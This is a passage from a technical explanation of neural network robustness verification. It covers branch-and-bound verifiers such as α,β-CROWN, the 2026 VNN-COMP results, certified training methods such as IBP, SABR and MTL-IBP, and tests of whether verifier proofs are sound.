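The constraints force h to equal z when a = 1 and to equal 0 when a = 0. If a can take any value between 0 and 1, they describe the triangle around the ReLU. A general-purpose solver starts from these triangles and splits on the variables a, so it also performs branch and bound.

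Both methods are exact, but they are slow because they solve many linear programs. Some ACAS Xu queries once took days, but in 2026 three verifiers settled every ACAS Xu query within the limit of about two minutes each. α,β-CROWN still uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks.

### Using what each split reveals

Fast bounding methods minimize a formula over the whole box of inputs. After a split, that box may include points outside the subproblem. Suppose a subproblem requires x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, and its bound is 2 − 2x₁ − x₂, with both inputs between −1 and 1. The lowest value over the box is −1, at x₁ = x₂ = 1, but that point violates the condition.

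β-CROWN, the part of α,β-CROWN that handles splits, adds a multiple of the condition to the bound:

2 − 2x₁ − x₂ + β(x₁ + x₂), with β ≥ 0

Inside the subproblem, the added term is never positive, so the new formula is still a valid lower bound. Outside it, the term raises the formula's value, so these irrelevant points weaken the bound less. With β = 1, the formula becomes 2 − x₁, which is at least 1, so this case is proved. Each split neuron has its own β, which the verifier adjusts with gradients, as it does the slopes α. The verifier can process many subproblems at once on a graphics card.

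Cutting planes, such as the constraint h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 1 in the two-neuron example, can make splits unnecessary, but useful ones are hard to find in a large network. α,β-CROWN can get them from a mixed-integer solver or, with a method called BICCOS, from subproblems it has already proved.

Suppose a proof shows that no counterexample can have neuron 3 active and neuron 7 inactive. BICCOS can record this in mixed-integer programming notation as a₃ + (1 − a₇) ≤ 1. The constraint also rules out many fractional values that the triangles would allow, such as a₃ = 0.8 and a₇ = 0.1. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) reports that β-CROWN proved 71% of the tested images robust on one MNIST network. With BICCOS the figure rose to 76%, close to the upper limit of 76.5%, while the average time per proved image rose from 4.3 to 6.9 seconds.

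NeuralSAT turns similar information into logical rules, using a technique from solvers for logical formulas called conflict-driven clause learning. Suppose NeuralSAT has fixed the settings of ten neurons, found that no counterexample is possible, and traced the reason to neurons 3 and 7 alone. It then records that no counterexample has this pair of settings. Without that rule, it might have to reject the same pair again for each of the 256 combinations of settings for the other eight neurons.

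### Shrinking the subproblems

Clip-and-Verify, part of α,β-CROWN since 2025, removes inputs that need no further work. At the start of the two-neuron example, the verifier has the lower bound 0.5 − x₁ on the margin. This bound falls to −0.5 at x₁ = 1, but it already proves that the margin is positive wherever x₁ is below 0.5, so only the strip with x₁ between 0.5 and 1 is left to check.

In this strip, both weighted sums lie between −0.5 and 2 instead of between −2 and 2. The upper lines become h ≤ 0.8z + 0.4, and the new bound on the margin is 1.7 − 1.6x₁, which is at least 0.1. The verifier has proved the network robust without splitting, after bounding two problems instead of five. On larger networks it still has to split, and it clips the resulting subproblems.

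Zhou and colleagues offer two versions of clipping. Relaxed clipping shrinks the box of inputs, which takes very little time but works poorly when the boundary is slanted. The condition x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 removes half of the square in the example, yet the smallest box around the remaining triangle is still the whole square. Complete clipping keeps the slanted boundary and uses it to tighten the ranges of individual hidden neurons, with the same kind of multiplier as β-CROWN. Earlier implementations of β-CROWN mostly kept the ranges from the start of the search, because updating them for every subproblem took too long. The new procedure runs on a graphics card and was about 880 times faster than a leading linear programming solver in one comparison.

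The table shows the number of subproblems and total time for the queries that Zhou and colleagues proved on three benchmarks. LSNC concerns the stability of a drone's controller, and NN4Sys contains networks used in databases and video streaming.

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million, 281 s | 3.1 million, 151 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
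| LSNC | 142.3 million, 115 s | 92.4 million, 99 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| NN4Sys | 4.4 million, 1,581 s | 2.7 million, 1,194 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

The number of subproblems is a poor guide to running time. Complete clipping always left the fewest subproblems, but it was the fastest method only on LSNC. On NN4Sys it took almost twice as long as running without clipping, because the extra work on each subproblem took more time than clipping saved.

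On harder queries, the extra work can reduce the total time. Zhou and colleagues also tried to verify a drone controller within three days. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN ran out of time. Relaxed clipping took about 58 hours and complete clipping about 22, though complete clipping still had to process 1.1 billion subproblems.

### The 2026 competition

The annual competition VNN-COMP is the best public comparison of these methods. In July 2026, its regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries. The organisers ran all the tools on rented machines of about equal cost. Each team chose either a machine with 64 processor cores and no graphics card or one of the machines with fewer cores and a graphics card. The people who proposed each benchmark chose its time limits, which ranged from 20 seconds per query for small sentence classifiers to about 20 minutes for a large image classifier.

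The best tool on each benchmark receives 100 points and the others receive a proportional share, so the maximum total was 2,400. A tool that finishes within the time limit earns no extra points for speed. The table gives results from Ladner and colleagues for the top five tools and for SuperSimple, which came ninth.

| Tool | Score | Proved | Refuted | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 94% |
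| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92% |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79% |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 78% |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 59% |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 46% |

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that runs an attack, computes linear bounds and then stops. It refuted 85% as many queries as the winner but proved only 27% as many, which suggests that splitting helps mainly with proofs. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect because SuperSimple ran without a graphics card, and the developers of some benchmarks had removed the queries that simple linear bounds could prove.

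The shares in the last column are higher than they would be on a typical image network, because almost a third of the queries come from the sentence classifiers, which have only one small hidden layer. On the other 23 benchmarks, α,β-CROWN settled 91% of the queries, NeuralSAT 73% and PyRAT 71%. NeuralSAT finished behind PyRAT only because it was penalized for incorrect results or missing counterexamples.

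The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, but its tool also won or shared first place on all the other 17, so the team's choice of benchmarks doesn't explain its victory.

The leading tools are becoming more alike. Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best ones compute linear bounds on a graphics card and combine them with branch and bound, as in the previous year. In 2025 PyRAT came third, behind α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, and Kaulen and colleagues list it as running on a machine without a graphics card. In 2026 it ran on a machine with one, as did the rest of the top eight.

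The method is now well enough known that a newcomer can reproduce it quickly. Researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and it took second place the first time it competed.

### Why a second verifier can help

A tool's overall rank doesn't predict its result on every network. The verifier nnenum came eleventh in 2026 but settled all 62 queries about the useful life of aircraft parts, as did the winner. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark of small photographs, NNV proved slightly more queries than PyRAT (93 to 88) but found far fewer counterexamples (12 to 31).

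The differences are also large within a single benchmark. On one ACAS Xu query, nnenum took about 2 seconds and the verifier Bright took 50. On another, nnenum took about 62 seconds and Bright took 20. In the 2022 competition, nnenum and the tool PeregriNN performed similarly on fully connected networks, but each solved many queries that the other couldn't.

The traffic-sign benchmark shows that results can depend heavily on the attack. No tool proved any of its 45 queries, but α,β-CROWN refuted 36, Vibecheck 22 and PyRAT only one. These networks use a function that reduces values to +1 or −1 and has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which probably made ordinary gradient attacks much less effective.

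A service with only one verifier may therefore report "unknown" for a query that another tool could settle in seconds. Before raising the time limit, it makes sense to run the undecided queries through a tool that uses a different method, because two tools that compute the same linear bounds and split the same neurons will tend to leave the same queries undecided.

### Time limits and cost

A verification run takes at most the number of queries multiplied by the time limit per query. For 100 images and a limit of 100 seconds, that is less than three hours on one machine. For 10,000 images and a limit of 1,000 seconds, it is almost four months.

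Most runs finish much sooner. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, β-CROWN proved 135 of 200 queries on TinyImageNet with a limit of 100 seconds. These proofs took 8.65 seconds on average, so at least 70% of them took less than 30 seconds.

The hardest queries can use up most of the computing time without producing a result. Ladner and colleagues describe a test of α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers, with 10,000 images for each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 (5%) timed out, and these alone took about 832 hours of computing. All six networks had been through certified training, which is supposed to make verification easier.

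Almost half of these timeouts came from a single CIFAR-10 network with ε = 2/255. α,β-CROWN certified 60.28% of its test images and timed out on another 14.33%, so the network's true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.61%. A client who saw only the certified accuracy might have the network retrained unnecessarily.

Doubling the time limit may not help much, because if every split leaves both halves undecided, the extra time is only enough for one more level of splits. A better plan is to give every query a short limit first and spend more time only where the result could affect a decision. Suppose a client requires a certified accuracy of 60% on 100 images. If the first run proves 62 of them, the requirement is already met. If 45 images are misclassified or have counterexamples, the requirement can't be met however long the verifier runs, and the money is better spent on retraining.

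Clients should also be careful about applying competition results to their own networks, because developers choose settings for each benchmark in advance. The organisers want to reduce this tuning. NeuralSAT's developers say that it needs no tuning, but a team using another tool may need an expert to find good settings. Before agreeing on a price, a client can ask the service to run about 20 representative queries and report how many it proved, refuted and left undecided, with the time, hardware and settings for each.

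## Training networks so that they can be verified

When a verifier leaves too many queries undecided, a team can change the network instead of raising the time limit. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) compared two CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture at ε = 2/255, allowing the verifier up to 600 seconds per image. The verifier proved robustness for 1.2% of the first 500 test images on the network with adversarial training and 64.4% on the network with certified training, which uses verifier-style bounds in the loss.

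### Estimating the worst case from below or above

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to make the average loss on the training inputs small. Robust training replaces the loss at each input with the highest loss anywhere in its perturbation region:

min_θ E_{(x,y)} [ max_{x′ ∈ B_ε(x)} L(f_θ(x′), y) ]

Here E is the average over the training data. The inner maximum is the loss under the worst perturbation for the current weights, and solving the outer minimum means finding weights that keep this loss low. Mądry and colleagues proposed this objective in the paper that established PGD.

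Computing the inner maximum exactly is as hard as complete verification, and training would have to do it for every input in every pass through the data, so developers estimate it instead. Adversarial training runs an attack and uses the loss at the point the attack finds, L_adv, which is at most the true maximum. Certified training computes a lower bound on the margin, as a verifier does, and puts it into the loss formula to get L_ver, an upper bound on the true maximum.

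The two-neuron network with the margin b − h₁ − h₂ shows how much these estimates can differ. Suppose b is 2.5, both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the loss is ln(1 + e^(−margin)), the standard choice for two classes. At the original input (0, 0), the margin is 2.5 and the loss is 0.079. The smallest margin in the region is 0.5, so the true worst-case loss is 0.474.

PGD finds this value from most starting points. If it starts in the left-hand triangle of the square, where both neurons output 0, the gradient is zero and the attack returns a loss of 0.079. IBP gives a lower bound of −1.5 on the margin and therefore a loss of 1.701, more than three times the true value.

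### Why networks that resist attacks are hard to verify

Adversarial training lowers the loss at particular points, and this may do nothing for a verifier's bounds. To see why, give the second input a weight w:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + w·x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − w·x₂)

For any w between 0 and 1, h₁ + h₂ is at most 2, so the smallest margin is always 0.5. If the attack ends at (1, 0), changing w has no effect on the loss there, so adversarial training leaves w unchanged. The IBP bound on the margin, however, is 0.5 − 2w, which is −1.5 at w = 1, positive when w is below 0.25, and exact at w = 0. Training on the IBP loss therefore shrinks w until the network is easy to verify.

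But shrinking w also removes information. When x₁ is 0, the original network computes the absolute value of x₂, while a network with w = 0 ignores x₂. If x₂ helps distinguish the classes on clean inputs, the network becomes less accurate.

In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) found a related difference in full-sized networks. They sampled 50 perturbed versions of each MNIST image and counted the neurons that switched between active and inactive. Adversarial training produced far fewer switching neurons than ordinary training, and certified training produced fewer still. At ε = 0.1, a network trained with IBP had about a third as many as one trained with EDAC, a strong form of adversarial training. Branch and bound may have to split every such neuron, so having fewer can greatly reduce the computation.

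### Why loose bounds train better than tight ones

IBP badly overestimates the worst case, so training with tighter bounds would seem better. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) tested this by training the same MNIST network with different bounds and measuring its certified accuracy at ε = 0.3. They scored each bound's tightness by how much it could prove about an ordinarily trained network.

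| Bound used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| Intervals only for neurons whose range crosses zero | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Zonotope | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The loosest bound gave the best network. Jovanović and colleagues also proved that a strictly tighter bound could never do worse if the search for the weights were perfect. The problem must therefore lie in how training searches, which is by changing the weights in small steps and using the gradient to predict how each step will change the loss.

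With CROWN, this prediction can fail because the bound jumps whenever the slope of a ReLU's lower line switches between 0 and 1. In Singh and colleagues' small network, if the first input ranges from 0 to 0.8 and the second from 0.1 to 0.7, h₂ ranges from −0.7 to 0.7 before the ReLU, which is exactly where the slope switches. The margin bound is 0 with a slope of 0 and −0.6 with a slope of 1. An arbitrarily small change in a weight can therefore lower the bound by 0.6, and the gradient does not capture this jump.

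Zonotope bounds change continuously with the network's weights, but the relationship is so complicated that the gradient is accurate only for very small steps. Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives bounds that are also continuous and don't have this problem. Jovanović and colleagues tried to fix the tighter bounds, but improving one property often made another worse. In practice, developers train the network with loose bounds and verify it with tight ones.

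### The main training losses

The simplest certified training uses the IBP loss alone. At the full ε, the bounds of an untrained network are usually far too wide to be a useful guide. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, measured that most layers of weighted sums make the intervals 10 to 100 times wider. Training therefore starts with ε = 0 and raises it gradually, a phase known as ramp-up. In the example, the IBP loss is 0.201 at ε = 0.25 and 0.474 at ε = 0.5, before it reaches 1.701 at ε = 1. Gowal and colleagues also mixed in the clean loss L, and reduced its share κ during ramp-up:

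κ·L + (1 − κ)·L_ver

Using CROWN-IBP bounds in L_ver raises the margin bound in the example from −1.5 to −0.5. Developers often switch gradually from these bounds to plain IBP during ramp-up, so the tighter bounds help at the start, when the IBP bounds are loosest, without disturbing later training.

SABR, by Müller and colleagues, applies IBP only to a small box around an attack point. Suppose the attack ends at (1, 0) and the box has a half-width of 0.25. A box centred there would extend outside the perturbation region, so SABR moves the centre to (0.75, 0). Inside this box, both weighted sums lie between 0.25 and 1.25, so the margin is at least 2.5 − 1.25 − 1.25 = 0.

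MTL-IBP, from De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, adds the two estimates in fixed proportions:

α·L_ver + (1 − α)·L_adv

With α = 0.1, the example gives 0.1 × 1.701 + 0.9 × 0.474 = 0.597.

| Loss | Margin used | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.5 | 0.079 |
| Adversarial, after a successful attack | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| MTL-IBP, α = 0.1 | 0.5 and −1.5 | 0.597 |
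| SABR, half-width 0.25 | 0 | 0.693 |
| CROWN-IBP | −0.5 | 0.974 |
| IBP | −1.5 | 1.701 |

SABR and MTL-IBP can underestimate the worst-case loss. For example, if the attack gets stuck at a loss of 0.079, MTL-IBP gives 0.241, about half the true value. The certificates are still valid because a separate, sound verifier checks the finished network.

Both methods have one setting, α, that moves the loss continuously from pure adversarial training to pure IBP. De Palma and colleagues argue that this flexibility matters more than an accurate estimate of the worst case, and they found that more accurate estimates did not necessarily produce better networks. The example supports them, since the adversarial loss of 0.474 exactly matches the worst case but does nothing to make the network verifiable. A weaker verifier needs a larger α, which lowers the network's clean accuracy.

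### How much of the progress came from tuning

For years, researchers compared new training methods with results copied from older papers, which had used different training schedules, verifiers and time limits. In CTBench, Mao and colleagues implemented all the main methods in one library and compared them using the same architecture and verifier. They also corrected errors in how earlier programs normalised data inside the network, and tuned every method systematically.

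In CTBench, almost every method had higher certified accuracy than in the published results, and the newer methods lost much of their lead over IBP. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the best newer method led IBP by 0.52 percentage points in the published results and by 0.15 points in CTBench.

CTBench reports one network per method, although each method can produce many, some with higher clean accuracy and others with higher certified accuracy. In 2026, Kaulen and colleagues compared methods across this whole range by searching for each method's Pareto front. A network is on the front if every other network found in the search that scores higher on one measure scores lower on the other.

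IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP were tested on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 and 8/255 and on TinyImageNet at ε = 1/255, always with the same seven-layer architecture. For each method and benchmark, an automated search tried 300 combinations of settings such as the learning rate, the length of the ramp-up, the training ε and the mixing weights. Fast, incomplete verifiers guided the search. α,β-CROWN then checked a selection of the best networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

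The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in percent. The last column shows the network from each front that Kaulen and colleagues matched with the CTBench result.

| Benchmark | Method | Earlier papers | CTBench | Retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 66.84 / 52.85 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 69.18 / 55.99 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 71.52 / 53.97 | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 |
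| | SABR | 79.24 / 62.84 | 77.86 / 63.61 | 80.15 / 64.44 |
| | MTL-IBP | 80.11 / 63.24 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.87 / 64.54 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.94 / 34.97 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 46.29 / 33.38 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 52.47 / 34.41 |
| | SABR | 52.38 / 35.13 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 56.06 / 34.26 |
| | MTL-IBP | 53.35 / 35.44 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 54.18 / 35.27 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 25.92 / 17.87 | 26.77 / 19.82 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
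| | CROWN-IBP | 25.62 / 17.93 | 28.44 / 22.14 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| | SABR | 28.85 / 20.46 | 30.58 / 20.96 | 42.10 / 27.42 |
| | MTL-IBP | 37.56 / 26.09 | 35.97 / 27.73 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

Some methods had been badly tuned. At ε = 2/255, CROWN-IBP gained almost nine points of clean accuracy and nearly four points of certified accuracy over its CTBench results. One reason is that later researchers had dropped the gradual move from clean to certified loss, which helped in the search. On TinyImageNet, SABR had looked much worse than MTL-IBP. After retuning, SABR has higher clean accuracy and MTL-IBP has higher certified accuracy, so the better choice depends on which the customer needs more. Differences below half a point mean little, because repeated runs with the same settings varied by about that much.

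Progress has stalled at ε = 8/255. The retuned networks in the table all have a certified accuracy between 34% and 36%, and plain IBP had already reached 34.97% in an earlier paper. The type of network may be the limiting factor. Melis and colleagues cite 40.39% certified and 54.84% clean accuracy for SortNet, whose design limits how much the output can change when the input changes. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may be fundamentally limited at perturbations of this size.

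All these figures are probably too optimistic for new data. Kaulen and colleagues followed the field's usual practice of choosing settings by their results on the test images, which favours settings that happen to suit those images. When they repeated the search on CIFAR-10 and chose settings using a held-out fifth of the training images, the fronts were worse for every method at ε = 2/255 and worse almost everywhere at 8/255. Part of the drop may come from having fewer images to train on, but a team should still keep its final test images out of every tuning decision.

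The study also shows that a team can save computing time by shortening the time limit for each image. Verifying the ten selected MTL-IBP networks for ε = 2/255 took 1,311 hours in total with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image and 208 hours with a limit of 100 seconds. For SABR, the time fell from 1,585 to 227 hours. The verifier proved fewer images robust within the shorter limit, but nearly the same networks ranked best, so the shorter limit is good enough for choosing between candidates. Cutting the search for good settings did more harm. That search took 237 hours for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 and 1,577 hours on TinyImageNet, which is more computing time than many development teams have for each new version.

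### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Adversarially trained networks are more accurate than certifiable ones on clean inputs, and usually under attack too. Two papers from 2026 try to transfer some of this advantage to certifiable networks through knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. In both, the teacher has the same architecture as the student and has already been adversarially trained.

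In De Palma's method, CC-Dist, the student learns to match the teacher's features, which are the inputs to the last layer. The training program attacks the student, computes IBP bounds on its features, and mixes the attacked features with these bounds. It then adds to the loss a penalty that grows with the distance between this mixture and the teacher's features for the clean image. The rest of the loss is similar to MTL-IBP's but mixes margins instead of losses.

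The table compares this method with the same training without a teacher. The figures are averages over six training runs. ImageNet64 is a large collection of photographs, each reduced to 64 × 64 pixels.

| Benchmark | Clean, no teacher | Clean, with teacher | Certified, no teacher | Certified, with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83% | 81.59% | 63.51% | 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13% | 55.18% | 34.89% | 35.05% |
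| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31% | 43.86% | 26.45% | 27.61% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 26.41% | 28.62% | 13.56% | 14.12% |

Variation between runs could explain the gain in certified accuracy at 8/255, but not the other gains. The teacher has to be robust itself, since De Palma got worse results with ordinarily trained teachers.

Melis and colleagues use the teacher's class probabilities instead of its features. Their method, AD-CERT, shows the clean image to the teacher and the attacked image to the student:

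(1 − α)·KL(teacher(x) ‖ student(x_adv)) + α·L_ver

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they agree. It replaces the adversarial loss in MTL-IBP and gives the student a finite target. If the teacher assigns 90% to "stop sign" and 10% to "speed limit", the student matches it with a logit margin of ln 9, about 2.2. Ordinary adversarial training has no such target, because a larger margin always lowers the loss. Melis and colleagues suggest that the finite target makes training smoother.

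AD-CERT reached 65.08% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, compared with 64.41% for the best method in CTBench. On TinyImageNet it reached 28.19%, compared with 27.73%. Melis and colleagues also trained AD-CERT and CC-Dist, another distillation method, in the same library with the same teacher, using settings tuned for AD-CERT. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, AD-CERT's certified accuracy was 5.40 points higher, while CC-Dist had the higher clean accuracy. With De Palma's own settings and teacher, CC-Dist comes within half a point of AD-CERT's certified accuracy, so most of the gap probably comes from tuning or the teacher.

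Retuned older methods are also competitive. On TinyImageNet, one of the SABR networks that Kaulen and colleagues found has 40.61% clean and 28.86% certified accuracy, slightly better than AD-CERT on both, without using a teacher. It is not yet known whether a teacher would improve these retuned methods further.

### The development loop

A team that develops a network for verification would typically repeat these steps:

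1. Train the network with a loss such as MTL-IBP.
2. Attack it on validation inputs, which are not part of the training data.
3. Verify the inputs that survive the attack, with a short time limit.
4. Inspect the counterexamples and the undecided inputs.
5. Correct the data or the settings and retrain.
6. Once the results are good enough, verify the chosen network on held-out inputs that played no part in any earlier decision.

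The attack in step 2 should be stronger than the one used in training. Many developers train with single-step attacks to save time. This can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the network resists single-step attacks but fails against multi-step ones. Durand showed that adding a certified loss can prevent this in some settings, so it can help even a team that only wants resistance to attacks.

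The team can use the results of steps 2 and 3 to decide what to change. If the accuracy under attack is far below the clean accuracy, the network has real weaknesses and needs more robust training. If few inputs have counterexamples but many are undecided, the team can raise α in MTL-IBP or enlarge the box in SABR. If clean accuracy is too low and the verifier proves almost every input that survives the attack, α is probably too high. When Melis and colleagues lowered α step by step on TinyImageNet, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply.

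Some inputs remain hard to certify whatever the training method. Mao and colleagues compared networks from six certified training methods on 10,000 MNIST test images at ε = 0.3. The verifier could not certify any of the six networks on 452 of the images. If the failures were independent, almost no image would have failed on all six. The team should check such images for wrong labels or ambiguous content before spending more time on training.

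Adding each counterexample to the training data with its correct label often repairs that case, but a perturbation region contains far too many inputs to repair one at a time. Suppose b in the two-neuron network is only 1.5. The verifier returns the counterexample (1, −1), where h₁ is 0, h₂ is 2 and the margin is −0.5. Training on this input can't change the weight of h₁ in the output, because h₁ is 0 there. If training reduces the weight of h₂ from 1 to 0.7, the margin at (1, −1) rises to 0.1 and the network classifies it correctly. But at (1, 1), h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 0, so the margin is still −0.5.

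*SMLE* (Francobaldi and Lombardi, 2025) uses counterexamples to obtain a guarantee. It limits the values that can enter a network's last layer with bounds simple enough for an optimisation solver to search completely. The solver looks for a counterexample within these bounds, and the training program makes the smallest change to the last layer's weights that removes all the counterexamples it has stored. These steps repeat until the solver finds no more counterexamples. Only this final search provides the guarantee, so there is none if the program reaches its limit on repetitions first.

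The method is meant for rules that apply to all inputs, such as never assigning two incompatible labels. Francobaldi and Lombardi exclude local robustness because a guarantee for a fixed set of examples would not cover the inputs the network receives in use. A team with an image classifier therefore still needs step 6, as does a provider advising a customer on retraining. Verifying the retrained network only on the inputs whose counterexamples were added to the training data would overstate its robustness.

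### The loss of clean accuracy

The main objection to certified training is that it makes networks less accurate on unperturbed inputs. In CTBench, the standard architecture classifies 91.27% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly after ordinary training, but only 78.82% after MTL-IBP training for ε = 2/255 and 54.28% for ε = 8/255. A customer whose product is rarely attacked would give up accuracy in everyday use for protection that is seldom needed.

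Most of this loss comes from making the network verifiable, not from making it robust. At ε = 2/255, adversarial training reduces clean accuracy by 2.6 points, to 88.67%, and MTL-IBP reduces it by almost ten more. At ε = 8/255, adversarial training reduces it by about 13 points and MTL-IBP by another 24. Adversarial training is therefore the better choice for a team that wants its network to resist known attacks and doesn't need a proof.

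The loss of accuracy is much smaller on easy tasks. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, MTL-IBP has a clean accuracy of 99.18%, compared with 99.50% for ordinary training, and the verifier certifies 98.37% of the test images. Many industrial tasks have fewer classes and more uniform pictures than CIFAR-10, so the loss may be smaller there too, but a team has to train a network on its own data to find out.

The loss in clean accuracy from certified training has also been shrinking. On TinyImageNet, ordinary training reaches 47.96% clean accuracy in CTBench, and the best certified network there reaches 35.97%. CC-Dist has since reached 43.86% with almost the same certified accuracy as that network. Better verifiers should reduce the loss further because they allow a smaller α.

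Supporters can also point to a theoretical result, cited by Jovanović and colleagues, that networks certifiable with IBP can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. A network can therefore be both verifiable and accurate in principle, and better training might find more accurate ones. But the result doesn't establish how large such a network must be or how to train it, and the lack of progress at ε = 8/255 suggests that finding one is difficult.

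Certified training may also help with some ordinary disturbances. Mao and colleagues tested MNIST networks on 15 kinds of image corruption that were absent from the training data. Networks with certified training generally kept a larger share of their clean accuracy than ordinarily trained ones, except when the brightness changed. This would matter to the maker of a weeding robot, which has to work in changing light.

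For small perturbations, losing about ten points of clean accuracy may be acceptable when a wrong answer is dangerous and the system can hand difficult cases to a person or a simpler program. At ε = 8/255, a CIFAR-10 classifier that misclassifies almost half of clean images is hardly usable, even if its certificates are sound. A customer should therefore set both ε and a minimum clean accuracy before training begins. The team can then train several networks with different values of α and choose the one with the highest certified accuracy among those that meet the minimum.

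## Whether a verdict of "proved" can be trusted

If a verifier wrongly reports a counterexample, the client can run that input through the network and see that the network's answer is correct. A false proof is harder to notice because there is no input to run. Even when the mathematics is right, a certificate can be wrong if the verifier has a bug, the proof ignores rounding errors, or the product uses a different network from the one analyzed.

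### Tests with known answers

Developers cannot easily test a verifier on hard queries, because nobody knows the right answers. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from the 2023 competition in which the verifier Marabou reported a proof for every query about a set of vision transformers, image networks built from the same kind of layers as language models. No tool had found a counterexample to any of them, so nothing contradicted Marabou. The organisers later found that its proofs were unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

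SoundnessBench consists of small networks with counterexamples that its developers planted and then hid from attacks. They start with random inputs and labels. For half of the inputs, they choose a counterexample near the edge of the perturbation region, changing every number by at least 98% of ε. They then train the network with a loss that has two parts:

- The first part teaches the network to misclassify the planted counterexamples. It stops once the wrong class leads by 0.01, because a larger lead would make them easier to find.
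- The second part is adversarial training, which removes other counterexamples. New perturbations tended to undo what the network had learned from old ones, so each step uses perturbations from the last 300 passes through the data.

Finally, the developers discarded every planted counterexample that strong attacks, including PGD with 1,000 starting points and 5,000 steps, could find. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. An attack can easily miss these because, in the two networks the developers examined, the nearest correctly classified input was on average less than 0.001 away from the counterexample, although ε was 0.5 in one network and 0.2 in the other.

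The SAT ReLU benchmark consists of networks built from logical formulas, so the correct verdicts are known in advance. According to Kaulen and colleagues, its developer generates 50 formulas that can be satisfied and 50 that cannot, then converts each into a ReLU network using a method similar to the one in the proof that verification is NP-complete. A correct verifier can find a counterexample only for networks built from satisfiable formulas, and a proof only for the others.

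### Which verifiers failed

The table shows how many false proofs each verifier gave for the three SoundnessBench network types where any occurred. The numbers in brackets show how many hidden counterexamples there are for each network type.

| Verifier | Average pooling (20) | Tanh (18) | Vision transformer (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 | 0 | 0 |
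| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 0 | 10 | 19 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | 0 | Not supported |
| PyRAT | 0 | 0 | Not supported |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because both compute bounds with the same library, auto_LiRPA. An average-pooling layer moves a small window across the image and outputs the average of the values inside it. The library assumed that the window always moves by its own width. If the windows overlapped, it computed wrong bounds without any warning. Its developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in its connection to the commercial solver Gurobi, but the exact cause remains unknown.

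Such tests also revealed errors by tools in the competitions. On SAT ReLU, SobolBox had 33 incorrect results in 2025. In 2026, according to Ladner and colleagues, SuperSimple had 14 and CORA had one. On that year's version of SoundnessBench, NeuralSAT had eight and α,β-CROWN had one. These counts include both false proofs and invalid or missing counterexamples, which are less serious because a client can detect them. The new tool Agate had 955 incorrect results across all benchmarks, partly because a last-minute bug spoiled the counterexamples it had found.

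Five of the 13 tools, including PyRAT and Vibecheck, had no recorded errors in 2026. But the organisers can detect a false proof only if they know the answer or another tool finds a counterexample. The verifier ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer queries that year, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may be right, but the benchmark's developers had removed queries with known counterexamples, so the competition offers no good way to check. Marabou's false proofs in 2023 had gone unchallenged for the same reason.

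### Real numbers and 32-bit arithmetic

Many verifiers prove a property for exact real numbers, but a computer rounds its results. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 binary digits of precision. The number 16,777,217 needs 25 digits, so 16,777,216 + 1 is rounded to 16,777,216.

The order of the additions matters too. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 twice leaves it unchanged, but adding the two 1s together first and then adding the large number gives 16,777,218. Different processors and programs add numbers in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different scores on two machines.

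Rounding can make a correct proof useless. Suppose a network computes its margin as

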